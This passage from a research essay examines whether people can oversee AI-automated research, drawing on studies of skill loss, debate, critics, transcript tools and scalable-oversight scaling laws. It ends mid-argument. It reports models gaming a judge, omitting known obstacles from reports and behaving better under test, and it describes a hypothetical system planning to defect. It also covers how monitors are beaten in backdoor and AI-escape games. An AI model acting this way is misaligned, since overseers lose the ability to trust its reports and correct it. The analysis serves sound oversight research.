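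Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered debugging, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was largest on debugging. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them to debug. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

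The averages conceal how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| They repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
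| They asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| They asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest group and learned the least, which is a warning for oversight.

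The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment measured how people learn an unfamiliar library, not what AI does to programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). The objection is fair, because an hour with a new tool can't show whether an experienced researcher's skills fade over a year of delegating. But a reviewer of agents' work constantly meets code and methods that are new to her, so learning from unfamiliar work is a large part of her job. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with a chat assistant, because people no longer have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

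Other experiments suggest that using AI can either improve or worsen people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised study by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse afterwards without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. People chose how to use the AI in both cases, but the results consistently indicate that access to AI matters less than whether people use it to think or to avoid thinking.

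Whether people use AI may be hard to control. In the first two trial runs of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

### Approval without understanding

Even a skilled reviewer can accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily and to search too little for evidence against it. Ankolekar (2026) describes a study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms towards a wrong diagnosis, regardless of their experience. So a company can't rely on senior reviewers alone to prevent this. Accountability may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less.

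Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with a slower change. They argue that people need a minimum understanding of a task to oversee AI that does it, and call this minimum the "cognitive integrity threshold". A person above the threshold can test whether an answer is right without being swayed by how convincing it sounds, reconstruct the reasoning behind it in the time available if something fails, and recognise when the evidence is too weak or the risk too high to go on. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another. Lin and colleagues call approval by someone below the threshold "empty oversight".

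Losing understanding differs from automation bias, which concerns how someone behaves when making a decision. A reviewer may question every suggestion and still lose her understanding over the next year because she no longer works anything out herself. Another may accept a wrong suggestion too quickly but know enough to recover. Warnings about overtrusting AI might help the second reviewer but would do little for the first. Paying closer attention would not be enough either, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than working out why.

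People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget the exact wording of commands as long as she understands what the program assumes, what must stay true while it runs, and how it could fail.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly when people's understanding drops below the threshold. AI makes up for what people have forgotten, so the work still looks competent until something unusual happens and people have to explain it. More reliable AI could make this worse by giving people fewer failures to learn from. The argument is plausible, but their position paper doesn't measure where the threshold lies or show that the collapse is sudden. Understanding could also decline gradually, with people handling fewer and fewer of the unusual cases.

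In either case, a company can't tell how much its staff understand from the work they do with AI. Lin and colleagues propose occasional tests without it, such as planting a bug and asking people to diagnose it. In a similar test, the researcher with the twelve overnight reports would use the logs, without her assistant, to explain why the uneven tuning made the comparison unfair. If she could only send the report back and ask the agents to find the problem, that would match the sign of failure Lin and colleagues expect in software engineering, where debugging turns into handing the work back to AI.

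## How tools help people check AI research and choose its direction

Reviewers who can't read or understand all of the research need AI help that leaves the verdict to them. Some tools split a question into parts that a person can judge. Others generate arguments for and against an answer, search records of what AI agents did, or help people decide what to work on next.

Suppose agents at an AI company propose a change to a training recipe, the combination of data, settings and stages that produces a model. The change would replace a fifth of the data in the last stage with problems that another model has written. In trials on a small model, the average score on twelve benchmarks rises from 71 to 74. The agents' records cover 600 training runs. A research lead has two days to decide whether to use the new recipe for the company's next large model. That model will take months to train, so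 a mistake would be expensive to undo.

### Dividing a question into parts

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones, and dividing those again, until someone who knows nothing about the rest can solve each piece. The tool takes the agents' evidence and a question from the lead, such as "is the new recipe better?", and a model breaks the question into narrower ones. Did both recipes get the same amount of tuning? Do the new problems overlap with the benchmark questions? Is the gain larger than the usual difference between two identical runs? Different people or models answer these questions, each seeing only the evidence for one of them, and the lead receives a tree of answers that she can inspect at any point.

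Ought, a non-profit that later created the research assistant Elicit, first tested the idea on people. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. The experiment was inconclusive because nobody could tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had held the players back.

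Ought (2020) then asked whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with narrower claims and short quotations for each, while a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was sound.

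Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose the cut-off for counting a step as sound after seeing the results, and other settings gave 59 or 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

The errors show why some questions are hard to split into parts. Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Other claims depended on the review as a whole. Quotations about "kids" and "brats" suggested that a film was about high-school activists. Ebert meant immature adults, but the context that made this clear was scattered through the review. A critic can also convey over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so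 in any one sentence.

The lead's question has the same weakness. Every check on the tree could pass even though all twelve benchmarks test short problems and the company wants a model for long projects. People who each saw only one branch would have no reason to notice the mismatch.

When every step must pass, longer sound arguments are also more likely to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument with five steps passes 59 per cent of the time and one with 20 steps only 12 per cent. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* describes a related problem in an early language model that worked through nested calculations. Every step had to be right, and the model made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper.

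Iterated amplification uses division to train models. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic version, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers that the two produce together. Then they repeat the process:

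next model ≈ person + current model

At first, the model might only be able to tell whether two problems are near copies. The lead uses many instances of it to search the new data for benchmark questions, and the next model learns to do that search as one task. She then combines this with other checks, and the process repeats. The training signal comes from her own judgement, extended a little each round, rather than from an outside score. Christiano and colleagues got amplification to work on algorithmic problems, which divide cleanly. In messier work, an error she misses in one round becomes part of the model that helps her in the next. Amplification also needs a way to divide almost every question, not just the many kinds of work people already divide successfully, because one question that can't be divided can spoil all the answers that depend on it.

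Ought (2022) made a broader case for supervising process rather than outcomes. Outcome supervision rewards a system for its results, while process supervision judges whether each step is sensible. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

A company that supervised only outcomes would reward the agents for the three-point gain however they got it. Under process supervision, a person would ask whether the agents chose the benchmarks before they started, tuned both recipes equally and reported the failed runs. Ought argued that process supervision helps with questions whose results take years to arrive, and that it gives the system no outcome measure to game. Agents could still learn to write steps that only look careful, and careful steps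 can still produce a bad recipe, so the lead also has to check the results. Ought conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single metric. This tempts developers to train that way, and the separate steps may then no longer mean what people think they mean.

### Critics and debates

A critic is a model that reads the agents' report and evidence and lists possible flaws. In a debate, another model defends the result, and the lead reads both sides before deciding. For example, the critic might claim that 40 of the new training problems are reworded benchmark questions and print the pairs. The defender might reply that two points of the three-point gain remain when the agents remove those problems. The lead could not have found the pairs among a million training problems, but she can compare them in a few minutes and ask to see the result with those problems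 removed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported that a critic model helped people find flaws in code that a model had written. These critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 critic outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

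Problems that a critic invents matter less if people check them. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed recipes have a serious flaw, and a critic flags 16 of those along with 16 sound ones. A research lead who rejects every flagged recipe will lose the 16 sound ones. If she instead examines the 32 flagged recipes, she can keep the sound ones without having to check all 100. Either way, she will miss the other four flawed recipes unless she also checks some that the critic didn't flag.

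Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Experiments up to 2024 mostly compared it with a single adviser who argues for one answer, and the results depended largely on what the judge could see. Judges were more accurate with debate when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the judge could see everything, which suggests that debaters had often helped just by quoting evidence the judge could not see.

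The single adviser did badly in these experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes another in which people made many of their errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage, since the experimenters made advisers defend a wrong answer half the time. Still, a report written by the agents who developed the recipe is also one-sided advice.

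Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which the adviser defended its own answer. They paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

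In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked much less once they had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they give the lead two things to test before she relies on a critic: whether it judges old proposals with known flaws better than she did, and whether she still opens the logs once she has its opinion. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

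*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges across five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. About half the participants started with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The p-value in the last column estimates how often chance alone would produce a change at least that large.

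| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Group of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| One person, debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

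Debate helped people, but the single adviser did not. But individual judges only went from below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options to slightly above it. Carro and colleagues think corrections carry over to related claims, although chance could easily explain that result. The AI judges started near 85 per cent, so they had much less room to improve and are hard to compare with the people. Discussion could also lead judges away from the right answer. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

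Developers can also use debate during training. In one common method, an AI judge scores a model's answers and training reinforces the answers that score well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a weaker model from Google's Gemini family judge a stronger one on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

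With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up as training continued. Without it, the peak was 72.6 per cent, and accuracy then fell. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is small. The stability matters more, because a company that trains a model on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop. Debate also failed at first because the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a subtle objection. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

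### Searching agents' records

A critic may work from the report alone, but the explanation for a suspicious gain may be in the 600 runs. Docent, a tool from the non-profit Transluce, helps people read large collections of agent transcripts. A user loads the transcripts and asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model finds and groups the relevant ones and points to passages. The lead could ask when the agents changed how they scored a benchmark and get a list of runs to open. She could then ask why they changed it, which she can't do with a written summary.

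Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in 2025, both creates and sorts records. A person describes situations to test. One model then plays the user and simulates the tools in conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying first. The lead could test two small models, one trained with each recipe, in the same situations. If the model trained with the new recipe more often claimed to have finished work it had skipped, she would learn something that the twelve benchmarks don't measure.

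Both tools are limited by the material they search and the questions people ask. If the agents never tried the recipe on long tasks, the logs contain no entry about the missing test. Ought's judges were poor at noticing missing evidence even in a short argument, and a summary of 600 runs omits far more. A summary can also repeat an agent's own account of why it dropped a run. If the agent left out a known obstacle, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes did, the summary would leave it out too. Petri has a further weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work.

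The lead can estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose the tool lists 12 runs in which the agents changed the scoring. She reads a random 30 of the other 588 and finds one more, which suggests the tool missed about 20 (588 ÷ 30). This estimate is very rough because it rests on one find, but she now knows the list is incomplete.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a framework for checking one model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates were 20 and 10 per cent, figures made up for illustration, a false claim would survive one check at most 30 per cent of the time. Asking more questions about the same summary adds little, because the answers can all leave out the same thing, just as several safety tests can rest on the same false assumption. The lead would do better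 to ask one question, open a few logs herself and have someone rerun the comparison.

### Deciding what to do next

Even if the three-point gain is real, the lead may have a better use for the chips. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, describes tools for decisions like this. For example, a user asks what would happen if California tried to secede. The tool works out what the question means, confirms this with the user, and lists possible scenarios with a probability for each. In an unfinished version of Elicit's own product, the answer is a table of outcomes, and clicking an entry shows the quotation it is based on. The user can also see how the tool chose its sources and built the table.

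The lead would put in the trial results, the company's past recipe changes and the options she is considering. She might get back a 70 per cent chance that the large model beats the old recipe on newly written problems, and a 25 per cent chance that it gets worse at long tasks. To know whether to trust these numbers, she needs the tool's record on earlier decisions. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average of

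(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose 60 of the last 100 recipe changes worked at full size. A tool that said 60 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as it predicted, but it would not help anyone choose. Its score would be 0.24. Another tool gave 50 changes a 90 per cent chance, and 45 worked. It gave the other 50 a 30 per cent chance, and 15 worked. This tool is equally well calibrated, but it scores 0.15 and tells the lead which changes to try.

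AI has come close to the best human forecasters on general questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its most accurate human forecasters still narrowly beat the best language model on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of the two. Developers have released several generations of models since then. The experiment that Chan and colleagues cite is closer to the lead's problem because it tested predictions about which of two research ideas would score better, and AI sometimes beat human experts. Neither result shows how well AI predicts harm that a benchmark doesn't measure.

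Forecasts about research decisions are also hard to check. If the lead rejects the recipe, nobody finds out how the large model would have turned out, so the tool's record contains only the changes people adopted. A tool whose forecasts are too pessimistic about unusual ideas could keep a good score for years, because people would follow its advice and never try those ideas.

Tracing claims to evidence guards against invented support, but a real quotation can still fail to support the conclusion, as Ebert's "kids" did. The essay also proposes testing whether a model abandons its answer as soon as a user objects. The lead could tell the tool that she likes the recipe, then that she dislikes it. If the 70 per cent changes without new evidence, the tool is repeating her opinion.

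The essay suggests comparing plans by having AI work through a long list of factors and consider how likely and how important each one is, whereas people tend to stop after the first few. This could reveal a drawback of the recipe that no benchmark covers, such as making the company dependent on the model that writes the problems. But the answer depends on which factors are listed, and a tool can give a precise-looking weight to a factor nobody understands.

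The lead's team, the safety team and the team that serves customers all want the chips. The essay describes Decision Mate, a project in which an AI mediator talks to every member of a group in parallel, passes on relevant information and looks for a decision they can all accept. Each team could explain what it needs without having to win an argument in a meeting. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests similar tools for companies and governments, including systems that handle confidential information during negotiations or check that parties keep an agreement. It also warns that such tools could help a small group take and hold power, or let people commit themselves to threats. Whoever configures the mediator in the dispute over chips would also have power, because they decide whose interests count.

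Most of these ideas are still proposals. Elicit makes one of the tools its essay describes, and neither Elicit nor Forethought reports an experiment in which such tools improved research decisions.

### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

Any of these tools could show the lead its evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or all three. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what difference this choice makes. They recruited people who were not specialist fact-checkers to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. This is much simpler than judging a training recipe, but it has answers that the researchers could check.

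The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote among them. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by how often repeated attempts gave the same rating. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, below the majority vote's 71.3 per cent. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

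Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance.

| What people saw | When the AI's rating was right | When the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and ratings | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
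| All of this, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Two AI cases for opposite ratings | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results and quotations improved accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings helped people most when the AI was right, but they also repeated its mistakes. Displaying the AI's confidence did not prevent this over-reliance. The short debate neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored it. When the researchers collected more ratings from people who had the quotations, and again used AI for the cases where it was confident, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

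That is one of the few demonstrations of people and AI together beating a stronger AI working alone. But no person checked the sentences the AI had rated with confidence, and by the study's figures, those contained roughly 125 of its about 236 mistakes. Similarly, if a company sent its lead only the recipes its tools were unsure about, she would never see the errors they were confident about.

For the recipes she does see, the experiment supports a tool that starts with the matching problems and the log lines, and shows its overall rating only after she has formed a view. But the best display may change as she improves. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the uncertain sentences. The display that included the AI's ratings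 and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help.

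## Whether assisted oversight still works when AI surpasses the people it assists

An assistance tool is useful as long as the person it assists adds something. The research lead may notice a problem the agents missed, or know something about the company's plans that they don't. But once full automation arrives, she may add nothing to the quality of the research. If most of her changes to the agents' plans make them slightly worse, a company that only wants better models has a reason to stop asking her. Better tools would then help her do a job that no longer improves the research, and whether she should keep doing it depends on its purpose.

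### How long people helped chess engines

Chess programs have already surpassed the people they assist. In freestyle chess, players can use any computer help they like. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with games that programs played alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams of people and programs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 program's choice of move. When the study ranked performances by the size of their mistakes, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places.

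Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports a view among commentators that human partners no longer added anything to chess engines in 90-minute games, but still did when they had about a day for each move. Four years later, the program AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat the leading engine, and Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a human-engine team.

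That was premature for the slowest games. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game in 2017 with a move he had prepared in advance. Engines had overlooked the move because it seemed to lose a piece unless they looked further ahead. In his account, engines based on neural networks ended this kind of success around 2021. He won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. People had also helped by choosing between engines that disagreed, but *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too.

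So many games are drawn that results can hardly show whether people still add anything. But people seem to have stayed useful in slow games for perhaps a decade longer than in fast ones. This is a problem for AI research, where automation increases the number of decisions and shortens the time for each. A research lead who improves a decision when she has two days might make it worse when she has an hour.

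### Experiments with teams of people and AI

Chess is only one game, and it suits computers particularly well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. To compare different tasks, the review used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results.

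On average, the human-AI teams performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a sharp difference. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks that show both patterns:

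| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference.

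Teams of people and AI did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between fixed options. The average gain on creative tasks was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

Most of these systems were older than today's language models, and many only made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes only from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, which fits the gain Jain and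 colleagues got from dividing ratings between people and AI. But the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The newer review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so few can have used models released in 2026. Better models would outperform the person more often, and teams have lost the most when that happens. These findings show that having a person in the loop does not automatically improve the result, but they are not evidence about AI research itself, where tasks last longer and often have no agreed answer.

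### Improving the work and deciding what it is for

The aim in chess is always to win, so a person can contribute only better moves. The aim is similarly fixed in the experiments, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a right answer and score any other answer as an error.

AI research has no such fixed aim. Suppose the agents correctly predict that a training recipe will make a model more popular, and they recommend it. The research lead rejects it because the model would become popular by flattering its users. She has decided what the company should want. A measure of how well the team predicts popularity would count her decision as a loss, even though she hasn't misjudged the recipe. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that comparing a team with the person alone can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's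 aims don't match human values.

A person can have two roles in a project, improving the work and having authority over its aims. Chess shows that people can lose the first role, but it provides little evidence about the second, since the people who organise tournaments still decide what the game is for.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report with corresponding authors at Fudan University in Shanghai, covers 769 tasks by 56 people who built an AI model with the help of agents. People made the final choice in 93 per cent of decisions about goals and 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods. For methods, most often an agent proposed and a person selected. In 76 per cent of the tasks where something went seriously wrong, a person had to intervene to get the work moving again, usually with an explanation or a diagnosis.

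The participants reported their own roles, so they may have overstated them. Over four weeks, the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5. The report concludes that each decision now depends on a longer chain of agents' work than one person can inspect closely, and it warns that human involvement could become a "placebo". Many of the researchers had also let their agents run without asking permission, because approvals slowed long jobs.

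### Authority without superior skill

People often have authority over experts who know far more than they do. Suppose a singer has a tumour in her throat. Her surgeon says an operation would give her a 90 per cent chance of surviving five years but probably ruin her voice, while radiotherapy would give her an 85 per cent chance and probably spare it. The surgeon understands both treatments much better than she does, but the singer can still choose radiotherapy without being wrong about medicine, because the choice depends on how much her voice matters to her.

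Her authority would mean little if the surgeon could decide for her by changing what he tells her. If he told her radiotherapy had a 60 per cent chance, or never mentioned it, she would agree to the operation and sign the form herself. She can protect herself with information he doesn't control, by taking her scans to another surgeon, looking up survival rates or talking to former patients. She can also refuse treatment.

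A company's board is in a similar position. The directors of an airline can't fly its aircraft or plan its routes, but they can set limits on risk, have outside auditors examine the accounts and dismiss the chief executive. If the chief executive chose the auditors and wrote every paper the board read, the directors could vote for years without controlling the company. They would eventually notice a crash or an empty bank account, but too late to prevent it.

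The corresponding figure in *Types of Handoff to AIs* is a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but he will approve whatever the vizier proposes, so anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind.

The research lead could end up more like the king than the patient. The agents choose the experiments, run them, keep the logs and write the report, and a model from the same family may answer her questions about all of it. They also choose which options she sees. If they try ten recipes and present only their top three, she can choose freely among those three but can't choose any of the other seven. To be more like the patient, she would need records that the agents can't edit, a way to have someone else repeat an experiment, and enough time to refuse before the training run starts,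 but she would not need to be a better researcher than the agents.

So the argument from patients and boards depends on a condition that can easily fail. The cases also differ because a patient can get a second opinion from someone as skilled as her surgeon, but once AI surpasses every human researcher, the second opinion must come from another AI system or from a weaker checker with good tools.

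### How often a weaker checker succeeds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a checker's chances fall as the system it checks becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a game between two AI models. One tries to get something past the other, which tries to stop it. Each model gets a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and the difference between the ratings gives the checker's chance of success:

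chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − checker's rating) ÷ 400))

When the checker and the system have equal ratings, the checker succeeds half the time. Its success rate falls to 24 per cent when the system is 200 points ahead and to 9 per cent at 400 points.

These ratings apply to one game, and a generally more capable model isn't necessarily much better at it. A model below some level of general ability can't play at all, and above some higher level, extra ability doesn't help, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between those levels, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. The slope can differ between the two roles, and that largely determines whether oversight gets easier or harder as AI improves.

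They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and tested four games:

| Game | What the checker has to do | What more capable models gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the one secret enemy | Both roles improved, the villagers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters hardly did |
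| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both roles improved, the attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Checkers improved, the AI's side hardly did |

More capable attackers did better with hidden faults mainly because more of their faulty programs worked. Among faults that worked, theirs were no harder to find. The hidden-fault result, which looks the most worrying for AI research, is therefore less alarming than it appears.

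### Checking in several steps

If a system is too capable for a checker to oversee directly, the checker could approve a system slightly more capable than itself, which then checks a more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more places to fail.

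Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first checker in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability in both roles. In one game, the checker has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, because hiding something is much harder than finding it. In the other, neither side has an advantage. Their formula then gives these chances that the whole sequence succeeds:

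| Number of steps | Checking is easier than hiding | Neither is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 61% | Less than 0.01% |

In the first game, intermediate steps recover most of what was lost to the gap in ability, but beyond about four steps the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit. In the second, extra steps only make the result worse. Checking in steps can help only when the checker would already have an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

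Engels and colleagues applied the method to the games they had measured, using the best number of steps for each. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These are the chances of stopping a system that is trying to win because the experimenters told it to, so they don't measure how often oversight of an ordinary model would fail. The games are simple, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers measured only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, and in practice they may not be. All the players were AI models, whereas in a real sequence people with tools would do the first check.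 Their own abilities wouldn't rise by 200 points before the next one, so by the fourth step they would be relying almost entirely on systems they had approved earlier.

### The chain of trust

The hope behind such a sequence is that people can end up trusting systems they could never have judged directly. It depends on four premises:

1. People can establish that the current system is trustworthy enough to help with checking.
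2. With its help, they can tell whether a somewhat more capable system is trustworthy.
3. A system that passes stays trustworthy when it receives new powers, including a part in checking its successor.
4. Each new system improves the checking by as much as the next rise in capability requires.

If all four hold every time, people can go on approving more capable systems indefinitely. The start of the chain is not yet secure, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes leave known obstacles out of their reports. Help from a trusted system also isn't always enough, because the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped only when they clearly outperformed the judge.

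The premise about new powers is the hardest to test, because a system might behave well until the test no longer matters. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers a system that plans to work honestly for six months and then defect when it gets the job of creating its successor. The paper argues that developers might be able to detect such a plan, and that this is at least easier than coping with a system whose situation has changed drastically. This is a hope, but researchers can test it on systems they have trained to have such plans.

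The last premise is that checking can keep up with the work being checked. It holds in games like Debate, where judges gained more from greater ability than debaters did, but fails in games like Backdoor Code if the trend continues.

Even if each step is quite reliable, a long chain may not be. Suppose each step is sound with the same probability, independently of the others:

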